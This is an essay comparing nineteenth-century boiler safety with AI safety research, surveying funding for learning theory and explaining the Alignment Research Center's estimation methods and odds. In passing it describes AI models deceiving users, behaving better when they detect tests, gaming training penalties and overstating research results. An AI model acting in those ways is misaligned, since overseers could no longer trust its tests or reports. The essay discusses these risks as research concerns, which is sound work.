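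Nobody was sure why boilers exploded. Some people thought the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then blew up. Others blamed electricity, or cold water flashing into high-pressure steam when it met red-hot iron. In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. Later that year the US Treasury agreed to pay the Franklin Institute, a society in Philadelphia that promoted the mechanical arts, about $1,500 for a set of experiments. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

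Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the work, which took almost seven years. One team built a small glass boiler, so that they could see the water, and a larger iron one. They also blew up boilers in a quarry. Their main findings were:

- Water did not decompose into explosive gas inside a boiler.
- Adding water to a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further.
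- A boiler could burst after a slow rise in pressure, though steamboat men believed that only a sudden one was dangerous.
- The metal safety plugs that French law required, which were supposed to melt at a set temperature, were unreliable, because steam pressure forced some of the ingredients out of the alloy.

Another team built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures. The Institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on materials in 1837.

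This was applied experiment. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson did not set out the main laws of thermodynamics until around 1850, and the most useful formula for a boiler's shell doesn't mention heat at all:

stress in the plates = pressure × diameter / (2 × thickness)

At 110 pounds per square inch (psi), the stress in a typical boiler was 110 × 42 / (2 × 0.25) = 9,240 psi. At 200 psi, it was 16,800 psi. The shell bursts when the stress exceeds the strength of its weakest plate or seam. Thermodynamics helps explain how much damage the escaping steam can do, but it can't show whether a rusty seam will hold. According to Bernhardt, the shrewder engineers stopped looking for a special cause of each explosion and simply wanted stronger boilers and better-qualified operators.

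### The laws of 1838 and 1852

Congress passed no steamboat safety law until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151, while *Blood and Steam* (White 2019) gives 81. The law that followed required an inspection every six months but didn't specify what inspectors should check. The inspectors' only income was the $5 the boat's owner paid for each inspection. As a result, many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

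The Institute's findings hardly reached the people who ran boilers. Its report on explosions appeared in instalments in its own journal and had a separate print run of 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from it in a report of his own, and the government printed 10,000 copies of his report.

The law of 1852 was much stricter. It created a federal inspection service, whose inspectors licensed engineers and pilots. Each boiler needed a safety valve in a locked case, so the crew could not tamper with it, and its iron plates had to be stamped with their quality. Once a year, inspectors had to fill the boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. This hydrostatic test is fairly safe because water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks instead of exploding. The law also limited the working pressure, to 110 psi according to Langlois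 and colleagues or 150 psi according to Bernhardt, but boats commonly ran at 175 to 200 psi.

### What made boilers safer

Langlois and colleagues estimated the rate of explosions and deaths on the western rivers, where most of the accidents happened, for every year from 1825 to 1860. Combining those rates with their estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled gives these totals:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
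|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 27 | 202 | about 50 | about 370 |
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–1852 | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

Historians disagree about why safety improved. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), John G. Burke credited enlightened regulation that replaced a failed unregulated system. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) likewise credits the combined effect of the 1838 and 1852 laws for a dramatic fall in explosions and deaths. Langlois and colleagues reply that travel was getting steadily safer before either law. They found no measurable effect of the 1838 law, but a large drop after the 1852 law.

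They also projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the 1852 law. The projection implies about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that happened. By this estimate, the trend alone would have cut explosions per mile to about an eighth of their late-1820s rate. The law, or something else that changed at about the same time, prevented nearly two-thirds of the explosions that would have remained.

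Other changes could also explain that later drop. By about 1850, boats were adopting glass gauges, which showed the water level better, and stronger wrought-iron boiler ends. Many also had a new pump that kept feeding the boiler while the boat was stopped. Most explosions happened at or near docks, where the old pumps stopped with the engine and the water could run low. But when Langlois and colleagues tested for a sudden drop in 1848 or 1850 instead, they found nothing significant. That makes it less likely that the new equipment, or the wide circulation of the Institute's findings in 1849, explains the whole drop.

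It is harder to say how much the research contributed to the long decline. Langlois and colleagues suggest that it may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their statistics included no measure of research, so they couldn't test this. The decline seems to have begun before the Institute reported, although the earliest figures rest on only 27 explosions, ten of them in 1830. Much of the credit probably belongs to mechanics who machined parts more accurately or made boilers easier to clean. Ownership also became more concentrated, which gave owners more reason to train and supervise their crews.

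Thermodynamics must have contributed almost nothing to the improvement before 1850. Applied experiments helped by disproving false explanations and informing the laws, but nobody can quantify their contribution. Enforced standards are the most likely to have had a large and sudden effect.

Cadwallader Evans's safety guard, which was based on the Institute's research, used a melting alloy to warn that a boiler was overheating. The Treasury had it installed on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. Engineers called it "humbug" and thought it took away their control of the machinery, which they sometimes needed to push hard to get through fast water. Bernhardt writes that the guard apparently didn't work well, and it had disappeared by the early 1860s.

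### Insurance and engineering codes

Boilers on land killed many people in Britain and prompted government inquiries, but according to Bartrip (1980), *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, the inquiries did not lead to regular state inspection.

In the United States, private insurance filled part of the gap. The steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865, killing more than a thousand people, and a year later businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Because the company had to pay for explosions, it had a good reason to inspect boilers. According to Design World, most explosions of the period were caused by rust and a poor understanding of materials, which inspectors could help address. Even so, the company counted 365 boiler explosions in the country in 1897, when thermodynamics was nearly half a century old.

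In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted rules for boilers soon afterwards, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with a national code in 1915. Many of its rules came from experience. For example, Bowditch, a museum curator, notes that the code bars boilers with overlapping seams from high-pressure use after 20 years, because such seams slowly crack. An inspector can enforce this by checking the seam and the date.

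### A reactor and a drug

Nuclear reactors are better evidence for Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who say that modern plants could not operate safely without deep theory. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each fission causes *k* more on average, and the average time from one fission to the next is ℓ, then:

power after time *t* = starting power × e^((*k* − 1) × *t*/ℓ)

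Most neutrons appear immediately, and if all of them did, ℓ might be about 0.0001 seconds. At a *k* of 1.001, the power would then grow about 22,000-fold in a second. But in uranium fuel a little under 1% of the neutrons appear seconds later, which raises ℓ to nearly 0.1 seconds. At the same *k*, the power then grows by only about 1% a second, slowly enough to control. This works only while *k* stays below about 1.0065, because above that the reaction can grow without the late neutrons.

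Nobody could have safely found that limit by crossing it. Physicists discovered the late neutrons in 1939, and Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in 1942. The team relied on measurement as well as theory, counting neutrons as they added each layer of the pile. They needed a theory of the chain reaction, but not a complete theory of the atomic nucleus, which they didn't have. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 showed that theory wasn't enough to keep reactors safe.

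Aspirin became acceptably safe before anyone knew how it worked. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and doctors learned from their patients which doses worked and that it could cause stomach bleeding. John Vane discovered only in 1971 that it relieves pain by blocking the body's production of prostaglandins.

But people had used aspirin for about 80 years before researchers found one of its dangers. Reye's syndrome is a rare and often fatal illness that can follow a viral infection such as flu. Around 1980, researchers found that children with the syndrome were more likely to have taken aspirin than children who had had similar infections without developing it. No one had predicted this from Vane's discovery. Cases fell sharply once parents were warned, although researchers still don't fully understand how aspirin contributes to the illness. People can therefore manage a danger without being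 able to explain it, but only after they have noticed it.

### How AI differs from a boiler

These cases show that engineers can make a technology work, and sometimes make it fairly safe, before anyone has a general theory of it. They don't show how often this happens, because advocates choose the examples that suit them. The cases are more useful for identifying the conditions in which trial and error works.

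Boiler explosions were obvious, and engineers and lawmakers could learn from each one. A model that deceives its users may leave no such evidence. The damage from a boiler explosion was also limited. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Bernhardt quotes, did not consider the deaths excessive given the benefits of steamboats. No benefit could justify an AI failure that killed most of humanity, and if such a failure is possible, AI is more like a reactor in the scale of damage it could cause.

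The hydrostatic test depended on knowing that pressure was the quantity to raise. Inspectors raised it above its normal level, and a boiler that held was probably safe at lower pressures for a while. AI developers don't know of a comparable quantity to raise when testing for deception. Some models also behave better when they detect signs of a test, a problem that boiler inspectors didn't face. A theory of learning might identify the right quantity to measure, but the history of boilers suggests that careful experiments might find it too.

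Steamboat engineers also had decades to improve the same kind of machine, because the basic design of the western engine was settled by the end of the 1830s. AI companies release new models every few months, and a lesson from one may not apply to the next.

One way to gain time is to limit what people use a technology for. *High-pressure steam engines and computer software* (Leveson, 1994) compared boilers with the software that controls dangerous equipment. Leveson attributed the small number of computer-related accidents up to then to restraint in letting computers control such equipment, and warned that this use was increasing dramatically.

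AI researchers have one great advantage over the Franklin Institute, which had to build a glass boiler to see what was happening inside. The researchers can record every weight in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they can afford to.

The Institute's grant is a closer precedent for Apollo's experiments on scheming than for learning mechanics, because it paid people to test specific beliefs about a specific danger. The Institute's experiments took almost seven years, but a law that measurably reduced explosions came 22 years after the grant. For most of the time between the Institute's report and that law, few of the people who ran boilers had heard of the findings, and nobody had to act on them.

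## Who funds this research and how much

Governments, charities and AI companies spend millions of dollars a year on research into how neural networks learn. Whether a funder should add to that depends partly on whether the subject is neglected, meaning that useful work goes undone for lack of money. The total is hard to work out because some programmes fund theory with little mention of safety, while others fund safety research in which theory is one option among many.

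### Money for theory

The Simons Foundation gives Ganguli's group, the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, up to $2 million a year for four years, and may extend it for another three. LeCun is one of the investigators. The foundation says the group will treat AI as a complex physical system in order to understand how large networks "learn, compute, scale, reason and imagine". It doesn't list safety among the collaboration's aims.

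The foundation had already paid for deep-learning theory together with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that supports basic research. In 2020, NSF and the foundation gave two teams $10 million each over five years. Their plans appear in the Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning*. A team led from Berkeley set out to study three hypotheses:

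- Having more weights than the data require makes a network easier to train.
- A network that fits its training data perfectly can still generalise, because the training method favours certain solutions.
- Depth helps a network to build complicated concepts out of simpler ones.

The other team, led from Johns Hopkins University, wanted to design networks that were guaranteed to be robust and interpretable. That aim is closer to safety, but neither team planned to study how a network acquires goals or learns to deceive. In the same year, the US Office of Naval Research gave a third team $7.5 million over five years to develop a mathematical theory of deep learning, according to Rice University's *Researchers set sights on theory of deep learning* (2020).

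The largest recent programme is NSF's *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It offered up to $8.5 million a year in new awards, each worth $500,000 to $1.5 million over three years. NSF justified the programme by saying that gaps in understanding would "soon limit advances in machine learning", which has not happened so far, and that mathematics could help prevent harmful side effects of AI. In the call, NSF asks for reliable and trustworthy systems but doesn't mention deception or loss of control. The call lists no deadline after October 2026.

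Some NSF awards fund work quite closely related to AI safety. A $1 million grant to UCLA and Purdue University pays for research on why networks memorise training examples, a behaviour that can threaten privacy and security. NSF also supports a project on the general principles by which features emerge, partly in the hope of finding ways to improve or control existing architectures.

In 2026, the European Research Council (ERC) chose to fund a new project called DeCoR, according to *Matthieu Wyart awarded ERC Synergy Grant* (Machado, 2026). DeCoR will investigate why different models seem to represent a sentence, its translation and a picture of the same scene in similar ways. Synergy Grants pay up to €10 million over six years, and sometimes more. Wyart's team at EPFL, a Swiss university, will receive €4 million of DeCoR's budget to work on the theory of how training produces these shared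 representations. Machado mentions safer AI as one of the hoped-for results.

### Cuts at the National Science Foundation

NSF's theory programme is bigger than the others, but with less than a month of the 2026 fiscal year left, the agency had issued over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years (Zhang, 2026, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*). Grants in the mathematical sciences were down more than 30% from their 2021–2024 average.

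Congress gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) $7.18 billion for its research account in both 2024 and 2026. But Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, a newsletter that criticises the changes, calculates that NSF's six traditional research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16%. They include the directorates for computing and for mathematics and physics. The growth of a newer directorate for technology and partnerships equals about a third of that loss.

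The president's budget request for 2027 would cut NSF's funding by 54.7%. AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research* reports that only about 7% of applications would then succeed. Congress may reject the request. NSF has also announced 12 new funding calls worth over $1.5 billion for foundational research.

These figures cover whole fields, so they don't show how much deep-learning theory has lost. The cuts may make it easier for a private funder to find good theorists who need money. But a private grant might only replace one that NSF would once have made, leaving the field no larger than before.

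### Money for safety

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to speed up research on making AI follow human intentions and stay under human control. It began with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. New partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists learning theory as one of 11 research areas, but AISI's announcement doesn't break down the funding by area.

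One of the funded projects is clearly about learning. Silverstein and Ganguli will test an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. If it does so in large models, developers could estimate in advance how likely training is to reach each kind of solution. The project will also examine whether developers could steer training towards a complex, aligned solution rather than a simple, misaligned one, the danger that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe. The work might also improve capabilities, because the researchers will test whether a change to the transformer speeds up training and improves performance.

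Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest charitable funder of this kind of work in 2025. It spent an estimated $12 million or so on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Open Philanthropy. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered much more, roughly $40 million over five months.

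Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 research areas in its call as favourites. Most of these were experimental topics, such as getting models to misbehave in tests. The theoretical study of inductive biases, including how likely training is to produce scheming, was one of the other 13. Open Philanthropy explained that people trust nuclear power stations and rockets because of well-tested theories, and that AI would benefit from something similar.

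Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds research on trustworthy AI through projects that last one to three years and can receive $5 million or more. In its call for research, the charity writes that the development of leading AI systems "resembles alchemy more than a mature science". It asks why models "converge on particular solutions among the many consistent with the training data", which is the question that concerns advocates of theory. But this is one question in a long agenda that also covers testing and human oversight. Most of the 47 projects featured on its page *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* have titles about evaluation, AI agents or the reasoning of finished models.

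Two small non-profits, Timaeus and the Alignment Research Center, work on theory specifically for AI safety. The Alignment Research Center looks for mathematical ways to explain and predict what networks do. The funders' announcements don't include either group's budget, so a donor would have to ask the groups directly.

### Adding it up

| Programme | Amount | Part for theory | Safety among the stated aims |
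|---|---|---|---|
| Simons collaboration | Up to $2 million a year | All | No |
| NSF and Simons, from 2020 | $4 million a year for five years | All | Only robustness and reliability |
| NSF, Mathematical Foundations of AI | Up to $8.5 million a year in new awards | All, though not only on deep learning | Trustworthy AI, in general terms |
| ERC, DeCoR | Up to about €1.7 million a year for six years | €4 million of the total goes to the theory team | As a hoped-for result |
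| AISI, Alignment Project | £27 million in one round | Unknown | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | Roughly $40 million planned | Unknown | Yes |
| Schmidt Sciences | $5 million or more for the largest projects | Unknown | Yes |

Leaving out the programme that began in 2020, the other three programmes in the first four rows add up to at most about $12 million a year. The world spends more than this on theory, because the figure excludes professors' salaries, ordinary grants in mathematics and computer science, research inside companies and programmes in other countries.

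Even a rough total of funding for theory meant to improve safety is a guess. If AISI and Open Philanthropy had each split their money equally among their research areas, theory would have received about £2.5 million from AISI and $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, or roughly $5 million across the two rounds. The true figure could easily be half or double that. Open Philanthropy's preference for other topics suggests that it gave theory less than an equal share.

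These sums are small compared with spending on AI development. In 2025, NSF and two companies announced $100 million for five AI institutes and a central hub, which would work on uses such as drug development and education. NSF expected to award at most $25.5 million over the three years of its theory programme, about a quarter as much. AI companies spend far more than either amount.

The gap between spending on AI development and spending on theory is poor evidence that theory needs more money. Developing AI takes huge numbers of chips, while theorists mostly need salaries, so theory would cost much less even if every good project had funding. The boiler experiments must also have cost very little compared with the steamboats, but once they were done, a strict law probably did more for safety than further experiments would have.

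The number of good proposals that go unfunded is more useful to know. AISI received over 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. If its reviewers thought most of the other 41 deserved money, alignment research is short of funds, and the number of theory projects among them would show whether theory is short of funds too. AISI first said another round would open in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants.

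### Whether others already do the work

Hobbhahn worried that this research might not be neglected, because universities and companies already study many of these questions. He was right about deep-learning theory in general. The 2020 programme alone funded two large teams for five years, and companies have their own reasons to study how settings change with scale.

Schmidt Sciences argues that companies have less incentive to pay for basic safety research than for better products, especially when the benefits are slow to arrive or shared by everyone. A company that found out which training conditions make models deceptive would pay for all of the research but share the benefit with its competitors and the public. Schmidt Sciences also thinks safety research makes too little use of academics, because the leading companies do most of the work on the largest models.

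The theory programmes' aims support this reply, because they include explaining why networks generalise and what limits their abilities, but not when training produces a model that hides its goals. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on some safety questions in learning theory, including whether a measurable statistic could reveal a concealed goal. However, some questions may be unanswered because they are too hard, in which case more money might not help much. Researchers also don't always stick to the aims in a funder's announcement.

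Companies study deception and misalignment by experiment, as OpenAI did with emergent misalignment, so the gap is more likely to be in theory that addresses these problems than in research on them as a whole. A funder could fill part of that gap by giving established theorists a reason to work on these problems. Silverstein and Ganguli both belong to the Simons collaboration, which doesn't have safety as an aim. AISI is now paying them to look for a safety use for an optimiser that Silverstein had already helped to develop. The grant's value depends on whether they would have done the same tests without it.

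### What an extra grant buys

Most of a theory grant pays for people. The Simons collaboration's maximum of $2 million a year comes to about $118,000 for each of its 17 investigators, including university overheads. That might pay for one junior researcher in each group. The grant to UCLA and Purdue provides a similar amount, about $111,000 a year for each of its three investigators, if it lasts the programme's usual three years.

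Open Philanthropy's call offered grants from $50,000 to $5 million, which could pay for a single project, help a new professor start a laboratory or set up a new research organisation. New laboratories may do more to enlarge the field than extra grants to well-known theorists such as Ganguli, Silverstein and Wyart, who have limited time and each already take part in at least two of the programmes described here.

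Computing power is the next limit, because a law that holds for small networks may fail for large ones. A model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much data costs about 100 times as much to train. Suppose a run with one billion weights costs $200. A run with 10 billion would then cost $20,000, and one with 100 billion would cost $2 million. A $1 million grant could pay for many tests on small models but not for a single run with 100 billion weights.

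Some funders supply computing power directly. UK AISI offers its grantees cloud computing and credits for using commercial models, for experiments it describes as "beyond typical academic reach". In the United States, NSF supports a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to advanced computing and data.

But money can't always buy full access to a model. Credits let a researcher query a company's model, but normally not see its weights, its training data or the copies saved during training. Someone studying how a concept forms needs all three. Researchers can get them for open models such as Pythia and OLMo, which let Tang and colleagues separate the effects of starting weights and data order. They need the company's permission to get them for the most capable commercial models.

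OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are partners in the Alignment Project. A funder working with companies like these could ask them to share copies of a model saved during one reinforcement-learning run, under conditions that protect their secrets. For a team studying how deception develops, these copies could be more useful than a second grant as large as the first.

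## The odds of success and the time available

The value of a grant for theory depends on how likely the work is to succeed, how much a success would help, and whether it would come in time. Few advocates put numbers on any of these. Paul Christiano did in August 2026, when he returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), one of the small non-profits that work on theory specifically for AI safety.

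Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning better than people at nearly everything. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before then. Including some smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its present level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He was recruiting for ARC when he gave these figures, which is a reason to treat them as an advocate's estimates.

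Christiano wants a backup plan because the existing methods could all fail together. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but a model may learn to avoid the penalty while keeping the behaviour. He thinks scientific understanding should make up most alignment research, and he calls work on how training shapes generalisation promising. But if very capable models learn to game their training however developers arrange it, all of that work fails.

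### Why sampling misses rare failures

ARC wants to estimate how a network will behave from its weights, without relying on a sample of its outputs. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million. The chance that a test with 10,000 random inputs catches this at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

Catching it with 95% probability would take about 3 million inputs. A model that answers a billion questions a day receives that many in under five minutes.

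Knowing a network's structure could make the probability of a rare catastrophe much easier to estimate. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that from outputs alone would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. eregis, in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, compares this to bridge-building. Engineers have quantitative physical reasons to expect a bridge to survive heavy traffic and storms, in addition to the observation that bridges rarely collapse.

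This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If any one of them guarantees the other two, the true probability is one in a million and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. A deceptive model could easily create such a link, since a single decision to act might satisfy all three conditions. Mike Winer of ARC therefore describes the aim as breaking a network into simple pieces that "can't conspire against you".

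### Following statistics through the layers

ARC's main tool, cumulant propagation, starts with statistics called cumulants that describe the inputs, and calculates how each layer changes them. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance (or, for two quantities, the covariance). Higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a normal distribution, or bell curve.

A tiny network shows the procedure. It has two independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each input passes through a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero. A final unit subtracts the second result from the first and again replaces negative numbers with zero. The average output can be estimated in four steps:

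1. Each of the first two units has a mean output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and a variance of about 0.341.
2. The difference between them has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 0.682.
3. If that difference were normally distributed, the final unit's average output would be √0.682/√(2π), or about 0.329.
4. Extreme values are actually more common than in a normal distribution. The fourth cumulant measures this, and including it lowers the estimate to about 0.313.

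The true average is 0.282, so the extra statistic reduces the error from 17% to 11%. In a wide random network, each unit adds up hundreds of numbers, so the sum is much closer to a normal distribution and the estimates are far more accurate.

### Results on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fully connected networks with random weights and a width of 256. For a given number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the software.

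The test on rare events is closer to the safety problem. Wu and colleagues changed the networks to output 1 if a certain value passed a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of passing the threshold. Using about as much computing power as 5,695 samples need, their method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. That many samples would have had about a 1% chance of including at least one such event.

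They also trained a small network by gradient descent on these estimates instead of on sampled examples, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC hopes that developers will one day be able to train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe occurs in training. AISI's Alignment Project partly funded this research. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on other random problems, including logic puzzles.

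ARC then ran a contest to find better methods, and when announcing it strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely. The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, written by the contest's organisers. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make ARC's approach more competitive. 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* beating sampling on these networks by a factor of about 200.

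jamesrahenry, a security engineer who entered the first phase, measured where the advantage changes hands. Sampling caught up at a depth of about 24 layers in networks 64 units wide, but only beyond 48 layers at a width of 1,024. That is mildly encouraging, since large language models are thousands of units wide. He also reports that two teams made the formula's answers about three times better by multiplying them by roughly 0.992, and that nobody could explain why this works. Even a contest about understanding networks had turned up a trick that people found by trial and error.

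### From random networks to trained ones

ARC can't yet do the same for trained networks, the ones that matter. It compares its plan to a proof by induction, where random networks are the base case and a further method would have to update the estimate after each step of training. This second step is harder because training can make particular high-order statistics important, and the current method ignores most of them. ARC hopes to watch training, record structure as it forms, and give that record to the estimator as "advice".

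Such a method would be a kind of theory of learning, though one written for a computer to use. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, so an automatic search could build explanations while the network trains. He thinks the second has less than a 50% chance of being true.

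A researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025 gives the ambitious plan roughly no chance. The main objection concerns facts that a network takes from its data. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, and nothing inside the network explains why. Any method has to leave some facts like this unexplained. But if it also leaves unexplained why the model behaves well when asked, it will miss a model that is only pretending.

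Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now has a clearer answer, which is to measure simple facts about the data and then explain everything the network computes from them. The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it should not count as a simple fact. This approach answers the objection in principle, but ARC has not tested it.

Even a perfect estimator would need a definition of what to estimate. Whether a model helped someone or followed an instruction too literally can depend on what the person meant, which the model's weights don't determine. Winer says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

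### What the bet is worth

A simple formula gives the size of the benefit:

reduction in risk = present risk × chance of success × share of the risk that success removes

Christiano doesn't state the last factor, but with a present risk of 20% and a 10% chance of success, his reduction of 0.4 percentage points implies that success would remove about a fifth of the risk (0.20 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.004). This is approximate because the 0.4 points include smaller benefits and ARC might have succeeded later without the present work.

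Any risk the research adds by speeding up AI has to be subtracted. The first row of the table fits Christiano's example, and the other rows change one or two of its figures for illustration.

| Present risk | Chance of success | Share of risk removed | Risk added by faster AI | Net reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% | None | 0.40 points |
| 20% | 10% | 50% | None | 1.00 points |
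| 5% | 10% | 20% | None | 0.10 points |
| 20% | 1% | 20% | None | 0.04 points |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 0.1 points | 0.30 points |
| 20% | 1% | 20% | 0.1 points | −0.06 points |

A small speed-up in AI progress can leave the bet worthwhile if the research has a 10% chance of success, but makes it harmful if the chance is 1%. This assumes the speed-up happens whether or not the research succeeds, as it did with muP, which made training cheaper without making models safer. If only a complete success would speed up AI, lower odds would reduce the harm along with the benefit. A funder who thinks success is unlikely should therefore worry most about by-products that could speed up AI even if the research fails. For example, critics of ARC say that a compressed explanation of how a model does something could help engineers build a cheaper model that does it too.

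A funder has to compare this project with others that might prevent an AI takeover, because when the stakes are this high, even tiny odds can seem to justify any of them. If a takeover killed all 8 billion people, lowering its probability by 0.04 percentage points would save 3.2 million lives on average. The former ARC researcher noticed this problem, remarking that any estimate above roughly zero would have been an argument for staying.

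Christiano's estimate is for ARC as a whole, but a funder needs to know what an extra grant would change. Suppose the same money could pay for a monitoring project with a 50% chance of removing 0.1% of the risk, which would lower a 20% risk by an average of 0.01 percentage points. With the other figures in the first row unchanged, the theory grant would do better if it raised ARC's chance of success by more than 0.25 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the effect of a grant that precisely, so the funder has to rely on judgement.

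A funder can limit the loss by stopping early. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. If a funder plans four equal yearly grants, and there is an even chance that the first year will show the approach doesn't work, the expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 grants instead of four. Stopping early only works if the funder and the researchers agree on a test in advance, such as whether the approach beats sampling on small trained networks.

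### Whether a theory could arrive in time

Simon and colleagues hope to see their ten open problems solved within a decade, which would be quick for a science but may be slow compared with AI progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The estimate doesn't give a date for superhuman AI, and nobody has a reliable one.

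If superhuman AI has an even chance of arriving within five years, and the chance is the same every year, the probability that it still hasn't arrived is 66% after three years, 25% after ten and under 2% after thirty. A theory that takes ten years to complete, and is useful only when complete, would then lose three-quarters of its expected value. Christiano's 10% already includes this risk, so it needs no further discount.

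Slower AI development would help, but Christiano expects that even a very good effort to slow it would gain months or years, not decades. He expects that time to be chaotic, with emergencies taking up most of people's attention, and this is his main reason for doing the thinking now.

Companies would also need time to adopt a theory. The law that measurably reduced boiler explosions came 22 years after the grant for the Franklin Institute's experiments. ARC faces a particular version of this problem because its method depends on watching a network train. The former ARC researcher points out that a company might keep adapting a model it trained before the method existed. ARC would then have no record of how that model's structure formed and might have to ask the company to train a new one.

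### Whether AI will do the theory first

AI may soon be better than people at developing a theory of learning, in which case it may not be worth paying people to do it. Progress in mathematics makes this a serious possibility. In July 2025, the best AI score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). If a theory of learning needed only proofs, paying for years of human work on it would make little sense.

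AI has done less well at open-ended research on AI itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results.

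A mathematical problem is stated precisely, and others can check the proof. Research on learning also involves choosing a question and judging whether an experiment has answered it. ARC's contest avoided most of this difficulty by setting a fixed goal with a numerical score, and AI did much of the work. Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code, while a person chose the directions and ran the experiments. According to jamesrahenry, entrants reported in nearly all the last write-ups from the first phase that AI agents had largely run the experiments. One person who wrote an 82-page report had never opened a code editor.

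This suggests paying people now to turn vague questions into problems that AI can work on. ARC already thinks it could make progress on some of its core problems by steadily improving a well-defined score. An agreed test of whether a proposed definition of a "feature" predicts a network's behaviour might be more useful than another year of calculations by hand. A funder could also keep some money back for computing power and AI labour, since both may be more productive in a year.

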